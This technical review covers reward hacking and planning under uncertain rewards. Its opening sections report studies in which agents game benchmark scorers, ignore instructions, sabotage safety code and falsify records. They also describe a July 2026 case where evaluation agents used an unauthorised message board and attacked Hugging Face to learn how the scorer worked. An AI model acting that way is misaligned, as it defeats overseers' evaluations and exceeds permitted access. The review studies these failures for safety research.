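The most direct evidence on coding agents comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), a report by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and behaviour of AI models. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in under 1% of its runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the rates might differ because agents could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. o3 is unlikely to have misunderstood what users wanted, because when METR described the behaviour to it and asked whether this matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

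BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a course participant's small replication on one RE-Bench task, in which o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. Telling it explicitly that it had to train a model and could not copy the reference one made no difference, but adding a line that threatened disqualification for cheating cut this to three runs in ten. In *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which compared five models in four scenarios, o3 again gamed the tasks most, often after being told not to, and Claude Opus 4 did so less than Claude 3.7.

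The behaviour has continued in later models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole despite an instruction not to cheat. In the same study, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence. None of these figures can serve as a general rate, because the tasks are hard, some make the scorer easy to find, and a language model often does the judging.

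*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, presents evidence that learning to game tests can make a model misbehave in other tasks too. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat in coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also scored worse on tests of unrelated misbehaviour. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. After ordinary training on human feedback, its behaviour looked good in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic ones.

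How far the misbehaviour spread beyond the tests depended on how the training prompt described the cheating. When the researchers told the model in the prompt that gaming the tests was acceptable, it still gamed them in nearly every run, but its unrelated misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The researchers had made the cheating easy to learn by supplying the documents, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

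### The evaluation agents of July 2026

The largest known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI evaluated tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be exploited, which the benchmark's makers had not intended. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

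OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised shared message board. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected string for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the benchmark's published description and inferred that the scorer would also check their records to see how they had obtained the string, a check OpenAI had not included.

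Hundreds of agents then worked for days to get past it. They tried to swap the target software for easier versions, learn how the scorer worked and falsify the records of their own actions. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scorer was built. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board when the attack began took part in it. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

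OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, said that the agents were after the test solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. The later explanation is based on the agents' own reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, says in a summary that the reason agents gave most often for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others joined for solutions to particular tasks or for access that the group could share.

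The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The main analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself produced about 5% of the activity in the incident. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

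A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong blamed the benchmark for much of what happened. According to this reader, the report estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be beaten in the intended way. An agent can raise its score on an impossible task only by cheating. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how agents behave on ordinary work, but developers will not always know which of their tasks are impossible.

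### Tampering with the reward signal

An agent that submits the right string without breaking into the software exploits a gap in the test, much as the racing boat exploited its points. Falsifying the record that a scorer reads is instead reward tampering, because it interferes with the process that produces the reward.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) built a model of this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. A corrupt-reward MDP has a true reward R(s) for each state, but the agent observes

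observed reward = C_s(R(s)),

where the corruption function C_s can change the number and may differ from state to state. A broken sensor, a mistake in the reward code and a falsified test result all fit this form. The agent should maximise the true reward, but it only ever sees the observed one.

Without further assumptions, an agent whose observed reward may be wrong cannot guarantee low regret. Suppose the observed reward is 1 in state A and 0 in state B, and the true rewards either match these or are reversed. An agent that spends a fraction p of its time in A has a regret of 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. The agent's observations are the same in both cases, so no strategy can guarantee a regret below 0.5, while the worst strategy has a worst-case regret of 1. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that if any form of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case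 regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

Two additional assumptions make progress possible. The first is that only a few states are corrupt. An agent that picks at random among states with a high observed reward, as a quantilizer does, will then usually pick one that isn't corrupt. The second is that the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. In an ordinary MDP, the agent observes a state's reward only in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reward against another source. If at most q states give false information and the agent can learn about each state's reward from at least 2q + 1 states, the majority is always right.

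This is a reason to score coding agents on machines they cannot reach and to compare several independent records. The July incident shows how hard that can be. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts misstated commands or their output. All the cases it noticed were small tests, and it found no sign that the agents had managed to edit the underlying record between 7 and 13 July. It also warns that more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

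### Does training produce a policy that pursues reward?

So far, the report has mostly treated the agent as something that maximises its reward. Alexander Turner challenged this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reward, in Turner's account, is part of the procedure that changes the network, and the resulting network need not represent reward or aim at it. A basic policy-gradient method updates the parameters after each action by

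step size × (return − baseline) × gradient of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action and the baseline is a typical return. The update makes actions with above-average returns more likely. Reward enters as a multiplier, and the network may never receive it as an input.

Training directly strengthens only what the agent has already done, so what a network learns depends on its early behaviour as well as its reward. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance per run of tampering with its score, 10,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of including any tampering. Training could then end with a policy that never tampers, even if the best policy for the written reward would tamper every time. If the chance were one in a hundred, about 100 of the runs would include tampering, and training would probably reinforce it.

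A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among terms closely related to reward hacking, but the two differ, since the reward in CoinRun was correct and the agent failed to earn it.

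The objection does not affect some results. Best-of-n picks the reply with the highest proxy score whatever the language model has learned, and the fall in the gold score under reinforcement learning was observed in experiments. The objection matters more for theorems about optimal policies, such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, and for predictions about new situations. Someone who assumes that a model pursues reward will expect it to tamper with its reward at the first opportunity, while someone who sees the model as a collection of learned habits will expect it to do what worked in training.

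Language models complicate Turner's argument because they can find exploits by reading and reasoning about how developers score them, not just by chance. If finding out what the scorer checks increases reward on many different tasks, training may reinforce that general strategy. Wang and colleagues argue that this is how small shortcuts grow into general ones. A model with this habit would behave much like a reward-seeker on any task that has a scorer.

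### What the agents' behaviour suggests

Some of the July evidence fits reward-seeking well. The agents spent days on a check that existed only in their model of the scorer, and they developed new techniques for it, which is hard to describe as repeating old tricks. One agent prepared a device to report on the scorer after the agent submitted its answer. The agent estimated that an associated attempt at tampering could help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20% to its own result, and it removed the device minutes before submitting. The o3 replication also supports reward-seeking, because the model changed its behaviour when its score was threatened but not when it was told more clearly what the user wanted. However, the replication covered only one task, and the warning about the score also told the model more plainly that its conduct counted as cheating.

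Learned habits explain other observations better. Agents repeatedly risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, and one took part even after noting that it would gain nothing. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this. But the agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little to lose, either because they had little budget left or because they had already seen the expected string and thought they would be disqualified.

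The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR tentatively suggests that the models may have learned that scorers ignore this reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. A careful reward-seeker worried about a hidden check would still have disguised its reasoning in case a scorer read it. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, so they could have learned the habit before the evaluation.

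Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence that pursuit of reward is not the whole explanation. The same tests rewarded the same cheating under both prompts, but the model misbehaved far more in unrelated ways when the prompt did not permit cheating, so the reward alone can't account for the difference. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of behaviour was expected of it.

One could test the two readings by changing the scorer so that it rewards an unfamiliar trick instead of a familiar one, then seeing which the agent uses. METR could not run such experiments on the main model from July because OpenAI had deactivated it and ended access to it, including for its own researchers.

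## A robot that meets lava for the first time: treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can treat its reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of its task, and work out which situations that evidence covers. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea with the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to drive to a target. Alice expects dirt paths and grass, so her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps with those terrains, and the robot behaves as she wants.

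The robot later comes to a place with lava. Alice never thought about lava, so the value her function gives it is arbitrary. If that value is not low and the lava lies on the shortest route, a robot that takes the function literally drives into it.

There was no lava on the test maps, so Alice would have seen the same test results if her function had penalised lava. The robot therefore has good reason to trust the function's rewards for grass and dirt, but not its reward for lava.

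### From a written reward to a set of possible true rewards

Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy, the environment the designer had in mind and a set of candidate rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to choose a proxy to the extent that it leads to behaviour with high true value in the training environment. For a proxy r̃ and a true reward r,

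P(r̃ | r) = exp(β × V(r̃, r)) / Z(r),

where V(r̃, r) is the true value, in the training environment, of the behaviour that r̃ produces. The number β measures how well the designer chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random, and a large β means that the designer nearly always picks one of the best proxies. Z(r) is the sum of exp(β × V) over all the proxies the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate once the robot has seen the proxy:

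P(r | r̃) is proportional to P(r̃ | r) × P(r).

Suppose the training map has a dirt route and a shortcut over grass that earns 1 more unit of reward. If grass matters, crossing it also does 3 units of damage, so the shortcut is worth −2 relative to the dirt route. Alice can write a proxy with a grass penalty, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one without, which sends it over the grass. With β = 1, she writes the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 if grass matters and 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 if it does not. If the robot starts with even odds that grass matters, seeing the penalty raises that probability to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77. With β = 3, it would rise to 0.95.

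Seeing the proxy doesn't change the probability the robot assigns to lava being harmful, because two candidate reward functions that differ only in the reward for lava give every proxy the same value on a map without lava.

Computing Z(r) is the hard part. The robot needs it because it differs from one candidate to another, whereas in most uses of Bayes' rule such a constant is the same for every hypothesis and cancels. Without Z(r), adding 100 to the value a candidate gives every route would make that candidate seem e¹⁰⁰ times better supported at β = 1, even though the addition favours no route over another. Z(r) has two terms in the grass example, but it has a million when each of six weights can take ten values. For each term, the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how the corresponding proxy would make it behave.

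Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways of approximating the sum over proxies. One uses a random sample of proxies, and the other sums over possible routes instead. The second approximation amounts to running the proxy on the training map and inferring Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

### Four tests in Lavaland

To test the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated random grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells on the test maps were lava. They counted how often each robot entered a lava cell. One robot took the proxy literally. The others computed a posterior with one of the two approximations, drew a sample of reward functions from it, and planned for the worst of them. There were four conditions:

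- Unseen terrain: the robot can recognise lava, but has never met any in training.
- Disagreeing sensors: two sensors identify the terrain and always agree in training. On the test maps, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other. This imitates the racing game, where scoring points and winning seemed to go together.
- Raw observations: the robot has no indicator for lava. Each cell produces 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain, and the designer fits a linear reward to examples of dirt, grass and target.
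- Classified observations: the designer first trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then attaches rewards to the labels.

The cautious robots entered lava much less often than the literal robot in the first two conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. All the robots did worse with classified observations. The classifier has to give lava one of its three labels, and on most maps it is fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

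These tests are encouraging but artificial, because no human designer took part and the rewards were simple. Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several planning methods on the first two conditions and kept the best one, so the results on those conditions somewhat overstate its performance.

### Averaging over rewards means optimising the average reward

The cautious planning was essential, because uncertainty about the reward often makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected value. Suppose the robot gives probability pᵢ to each candidate reward Rᵢ. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so its expected value is

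Σᵢ pᵢ × [Σ η(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a)] = Σ η(s, a) × [Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)],

where the sums without an index run over all pairs of state and action. The right-hand side is the policy's value under the mean reward. Since this is true of every policy, the robot ranks policies exactly as it would if it were certain that the mean reward was correct.

The proof takes the occupancy η(s, a) out of the average over rewards, which is valid only if the occupancy doesn't depend on which reward is right. This condition holds if the robot knows the transition probabilities and receives no further evidence about the reward that it could act on.

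Suppose crossing one lava cell gains the robot 4 units of reward over taking the detour, before counting the effect of the lava. Lava is harmless with probability 0.9 and has a reward of −20 with probability 0.1, so its mean reward is −2. A robot that maximizes expected reward values crossing at 4 − 2 = 2 and crosses, just as it would if lava were certain to have a reward of −2. A robot that plans for the worst case values crossing at 4 − 20 = −16 and takes the detour.

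Uncertainty can therefore change what the robot does only if it shifts the mean, if the robot can learn more about the reward, or if the robot is averse to risk. The mean shifts enough here if the probability of harm is above 0.2, because the expected penalty is then more than 4. But if the robot thinks a reward for lava is as likely as an equal penalty, the mean is 0 and the robot drives straight across. Inverse reward design might therefore not have kept Alice's robot out of the lava without cautious planning.

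Learning matters if the robot can find out which reward is right before it chooses, for instance by asking a person. It would then cross nine times out of ten and take the detour otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. That is 1.6 more than it expects from crossing without the answer, so it should be willing to give up as much as 1.6 in reward to find out, whereas a robot certain of the mean reward would give up nothing. Learning also creates a risk, because an agent that acts while it is still learning may be able to steer the process towards a reward it prefers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) analyses this risk and calls a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions cannot influence the expected result of the process.

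Instead of planning for the worst case, a risk-averse robot could subtract k times the variance from the expected value. The variance of the lava's reward is 36, so this robot crosses if k is below 2/36, or about 0.06.

### Choosing how to be cautious

Planning for the worst case can give different answers depending on where the designer sets a feature's zero point. For example, if the feature's weight is either 1 or −1 and two routes contain 1 and 2 units of it, their worst-case rewards are −1 and −2, so the robot takes the first route. If the designer instead measures the feature from the second route's level, the routes contain −1 and 0 units. Their worst-case rewards are then −1 and 0, so the robot takes the second route, even though the difference in reward between the routes is unchanged under either weight.

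Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured each plan against a reference. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best as the reference, and using it encourages the robot to act as it did in training.

In the experiments, taking the worst case separately at each step was also much safer than taking it once for the whole route, probably because the robot works from a limited sample of reward functions. Suppose two unfamiliar terrains are each harmful with probability 0.1, independently, and the robot draws 30 reward functions. The chance that both terrains are harmful somewhere in the sample is 92%, and a robot that checks each step separately will then recognize both dangers, even if they appear in different functions. A robot that judges the whole route by a single function can account for both dangers only if they appear in the same one, and the chance of that is 26%.

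### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The approximation that turns Alice's proxy into demonstrations comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward behind it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for it.

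The garden with the flowerbed shows why many rewards can fit the same behaviour. If the householder always walks round the bed, any penalty of 2 or more for damaging it explains the choice. A robot that assumed a penalty of 3 and one that assumed 30 would both take the path in this garden, but if crossing the bed saved ten steps, only the robot that assumed 3 would cross. Watching the householder in many gardens would narrow the range of possible penalties.

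Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed computing a probability for each reward instead of picking one. A common model of behaviour is the exponential rule from the garden example, here written exp(β × Q⋆), under which people sometimes slip. We can then use how often they slip to estimate how much more they value the better action. With β = 1, someone who takes the path 88% of the time and crosses the bed otherwise values taking the path about 2 more than crossing the bed.

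### When the person may be irrational

Real people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program can infer about people's preferences without assuming that they choose well. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. The program observes only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

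The householder may walk round the flower bed because she loves flowers and plans well. She may instead hate flowers and plan so badly that she always picks the worst option by her own standards, or she may care about nothing and walk round the bed out of habit. More observations will not show which explanation is right, because all three can predict the same behaviour in every garden.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The habit explanation is nearly that short, because it consists of the behaviour and a reward of zero. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so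 "loves flowers" and "hates flowers" are about equally simple explanations.

The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally, and their results on length hold only for programming languages that can express basic operations briefly.

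They conclude that a program needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which it cannot get from observation. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. Inverse reward design also relies on one, that designers tend to choose proxies that work in training.

### Small errors in the model of the person

Any such assumption will be at least slightly wrong. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reports that the model in which people always choose optimally is highly sensitive to errors, while the model with random slips tolerates at least moderate ones. But neither model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

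Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the resulting errors can be. Their distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, no distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards can be guaranteed.

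Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.9 can reach a goal directly or through a halfway point. Now add 900 to the reward for going to the halfway point and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the step after it. At a discount factor of 0.9, these changes form a potential-based bonus, so they don't change the person's behaviour. At 0.91, they add up to 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, which could easily change which route is better. A learner that assumes 0.91 sees the same behaviour with or without the changes and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong in at least one case. Scaling up both changes would make the error arbitrarily large.

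Wrong transition probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a robot that steps right lands directly to the right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3. A reward function that gives 1 for every landing averages 1 per step, and so does one that gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first gives 1 for stepping right and the second gives −1.

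These are worst-case results. Few people have rewards of 900 and −1,000 that almost cancel, and a learner could exclude such candidates in advance, as long as it kept the true reward. Inverse reward design is also less vulnerable to these errors, because the robot generates the behaviour itself, using a known discount factor.

### Objections to inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. If a new object gives a reward of 20 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, collecting it is worth 17.9 on average, but a robot that plans for the worst case leaves it alone.

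The method also requires the robot to know which environment the designer had in mind. If Alice had tested the robot near lava and decided that the lava was harmless, but the robot had no information about those tests, it would keep making pointless detours.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that if the designer is wrong about the environment, there may be no single true reward to infer. In their example, one switch takes a robot to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward that seems right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong switch. But this happens only if the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for being in the safe state would work whichever switch led there.

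Their alternative is to work out which states the designer might want the robot to visit or avoid, given the designer's beliefs, and to ask about them when the robot cannot satisfy every possibility. On grids of up to 12 by 12 squares, this method asked between about 1 and 14 questions on average and never violated the designer's expectations. Their version of inverse reward design violated between about 1 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison is unfair because that version left out the inference over rewards and could not ask questions, while their method knew exactly what the designer believed.

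The robot also cannot learn the true reward, however much evidence it gets, if that reward is not among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and note that this would probably fail if the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. In their pictures, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so a weighted sum that penalises lava and grass must also penalise the target.

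Finally, the model treats designers' mistakes as random. A designer who habitually forgets the same kind of cost does not fit it.

### Asking the designer to compare reward functions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes how to get more information from the designer by asking questions. In its example, Alice is designing a program that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. She adjusts the weights for stops and price until the program picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She doesn't notice that she has forgotten red-eyes, and the next time, the program books a cheaper red-eye.

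Inverse reward design learns from Alice's final weights only that the $7 flight was the best available. Mindermann and colleagues instead have the program offer her two reward functions. The first would make it book a $6 red-eye, and the second an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best, but her choice of the second function shows that she dislikes red-eyes.

The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain about the true reward. Small questions also make inference take less computation, because Z(r) then covers only the few reward functions offered in the question.

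Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers who answered 20 questions, on a flight-booking task and on 10-by-10 grids. They then measured the agent's regret in new environments. The agent optimised the mean reward, so any improvement came from learning rather than caution. It learned more at first when designers chose from the full set of proxies, but questions offering only a few proxies gave lower regret after as few as five answers. In another test, the true reward included interactions between features, but the agent considered only weighted sums. Since the true reward was not among its candidates, the agent, as expected, became confident and still had high regret.

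If the training environment has no lava, questions about that environment cannot teach the robot about lava, because no answer would depend on it. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) therefore collects the environments the robot meets in use and asks about them in batches. The designer answers each question separately for every environment in the batch, and the robot carries what it has learned into the next batch. In tests on 12-by-12 grids, the robot adapted quickly to features it had never met. Until the designer answers, the robot still has to decide what to do about the new terrain, so Liampas has it plan for the worst case or subtract a penalty for variance.

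## Three policies and two possible rewards: choosing when the reward is only partly known

A robot that cannot wait for its designer's answer has to choose a policy while several rewards are still possible. Decision theory has more than one rule for making this choice, and the rules can lead to different policies even in a very small problem.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to two patches of soil. With probability 0.9 the soil is bare and crossing it does no harm. With probability 0.1 the householder has sown seed in both patches, and each crossing does 6 units of damage. Policy A crosses both patches, B crosses one, and C stays off the soil but makes fewer deliveries.

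| Policy | Value if bare | Value if sown | Expected value | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −2 | 8.8 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 6.4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 8 |

On bare soil the best value is 10, so B's regret is 3 and C's is 8. On sown soil the best value is 2, so A's regret is 4 and B's is 1.

For an MDP whose reward lies in a known set, write V_r(π) for the value of policy π under reward r, and V_r⋆ for the best value any policy achieves under r. The three rules are:

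- Expected value: choose the policy with the highest Σ p(r) V_r(π), where p(r) is the probability of r. Here that is A.
- Maximin, or the worst-case rule: choose the policy with the highest minimum of V_r(π) over the set. Here that is C.
- Minimax regret: choose the policy with the lowest maximum of V_r⋆ − V_r(π) over the set. Here that is B.

The robot can lower its maximum regret further by choosing between policies at random. If it follows A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time, its average regret is 2 on either kind of soil. However, no mixture of policies has a better worst case than C.

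### For and against each rule

Only the expected-value rule uses the probabilities, and if they are right, it does best on average. It is also easy to compute, because it means solving an ordinary MDP with the mean reward, which here is a damage of 0.6 per crossing. The robot would switch from A to B only if the chance of seed rose above one half.

However, the designer may have no good basis for such probabilities, and the result depends on how the possible rewards are scaled relative to each other. Multiplying every value in the "sown" column by 10 preserves the order of the policies within that column, but A's expected value falls to 7 and B's rises to 7.3, so the rule now picks B. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, acknowledges that averaging over utility functions requires assumptions about their scale, and suggests thinking of utility as money.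 The other two rules also compare figures across columns, so the same change moves maximin from C to B and minimax regret from B to C.

Maximin chooses C, which is worth 2 whichever reward is true. That guarantee matters if falling below some level would be unacceptable, but it makes the robot act as if the chance of seed were at least five sixths, whatever the evidence. Xu and Mannor warn that worst-case policies may be too conservative, and compute every efficient trade-off between a policy's worst case and its value under the reward the designer takes as standard. In the table, moving from C to B lowers the worst case by 1 and raises the value on bare soil by 5. Moving from B to A lowers the worst case by 3 and raises the value on bare soil by only 3, so a designer might well choose B.

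In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier (2012) note that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. They prefer it to maximin because it counts a low value against a policy only if some other policy would have done better under the same reward. It also guarantees that no policy can beat B by more than 3. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of how to choose public policies from data, says that regret is hard to interpret concretely, but offers one interpretation as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay.

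Like maximin, minimax regret does not use probabilities. If a crossing might do 14 units of damage, B's maximum regret is 9 and C's is 8, so a robot that does not mix policies picks C even if the chance of that damage is one in a million. Adding a policy that the robot rejects can also change its choice among the others. Suppose a fourth policy crosses the soil six times and is worth 16 if the soil is bare and −20 if it is sown. The robot rejects this policy because its maximum regret is 22, but the policy raises the best value on bare soil to 16. That brings A's maximum regret to 6 and B's to 9, so the robot switches from B to A. Under the other two rules, a new option never changes the order of the old ones.

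### When the worst-case rule becomes useless

Maximin gives no guidance if some possible reward is equally bad for every policy. Suppose the parcels may already be ruined, in which case A, B and C are each worth −5. All three then have the same worst case. Minimax regret still picks B, because every policy has zero regret when the parcels are ruined.

The same thing happens when the designer knows too little. If the designer knows only that every reward lies between −1 and 1, the worst case is −1 at every step. Every policy then has a worst-case value of −1/(1 − γ), because occupancies always add up to 1/(1 − γ). Minimax regret still distinguishes between policies, but not very usefully. With one state and two actions, the minimax-regret policy takes each action half the time.

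Maximin also depends on each reward's zero point, as it did for the robot near lava. Minimax regret does not, because it measures how far a policy's value under each reward falls below that of the best policy for that reward.

### Uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions

Most research on robust MDPs, which plans for the worst model in a set, concerns uncertain transition probabilities. Uncertain rewards are easier, as Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. With K possible rewards, the maximin policy solves a linear program:

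maximise t, subject to t ≤ Σ η(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for i = 1, …, K,

where η can be any occupancy measure that some policy achieves. This works because value is linear in the reward. It is not linear in the transition probabilities. For example, if a state pays 1 per step and the agent stays in it with probability p, its value is 1/(1 − γp).

Methods for uncertain transitions therefore usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the worst case in one state doesn't limit the worst case in another. The planner can then work state by state, much as with the Bellman equation. For rewards, this assumption can be needlessly pessimistic. Suppose the householder has sown exactly one of the two patches, but the robot doesn't know which. A crosses both patches, so it always does 6 units of damage and is worth 4. This makes A the maximin choice. A planner that treated the patches separately would count both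 as sown, value A at −2 and pick C.

If rewards and transitions are both uncertain, the planner again needs rectangularity or a similar condition, and even that may not be enough. Grand-Clément proves that when the reward can depend on the next state, finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

### Computing minimax regret

For a short list of possible reward functions, finding the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is also a linear program. But a designer is more likely to give a range for the reward of each state-action pair. With 50 pairs, the upper and lower limits alone can be combined into about 10¹⁵ reward functions. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) credits Xu and Mannor with proving in 2009 that minimising worst-case regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard.

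Regan and Boutilier avoid listing all the combinations by alternating between two steps:

1. Find the policy with the lowest maximum regret on a short list of rewards.
2. Search the whole set for the reward that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is no higher than on the list, stop. Otherwise add the reward to the list and return to step 1.

In the soil example, suppose the list starts with only the bare-soil reward. Step 1 gives policy A, which has no regret under that reward. Step 2 finds the sown-soil reward, under which A earns 4 less than C, and adds it to the list. Step 1 then gives the mixture of A and B, with a regret of 2, and step 2 finds no reward under which the mixture's regret is higher.

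Step 2 takes most of the time, because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) speeds it up by checking only nondominated policies, those that are optimal for some reward in the set, since the policy to compare against must be one of them. This took about a tenth of the time on very small problems.

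The number of nondominated policies depends mainly on how many parameters define the reward. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number only from about 3 to 11. With 64 states, going from two reward parameters to eight raised it from 2 to about 6,100, and finding them took 22 hours on average. Many practical rewards are sums over a few attributes, and Regan and Boutilier developed questions for eliciting such rewards in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*.

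### Shrinking the set with questions

Regan and Boutilier mainly wanted to decide which questions to ask about the reward. In a bound query, they ask whether the reward for one action in one state is at least b, the midpoint of its current range, so either answer halves the range. People find it hard to judge such numbers, but they can answer by comparing a certain outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

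Suppose the damage per crossing could be anything from 0 to 6, and the robot asks whether it is at least 3. If the answer is no, A is optimal for every remaining value, and the robot can stop asking without learning the exact damage. If the answer is yes, B can lose at most 1.

Regan and Boutilier choose which range to ask about by its width, weighted by how often the current policy, or the policy it is compared with, visits the corresponding state and action. On 20 random MDPs with 50 reward parameters each, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The total width of the ranges was still about 68% of its original value. Always halving the widest range reduced the total to about 16%, but regret fell more slowly.

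In another task, a program divides computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions based on regret, which covered only 12% of the pairs. Questions based on maximin covered 68%. In the random MDPs, questions based on regret even led to better worst-case values than questions based on maximin, except at the very beginning.

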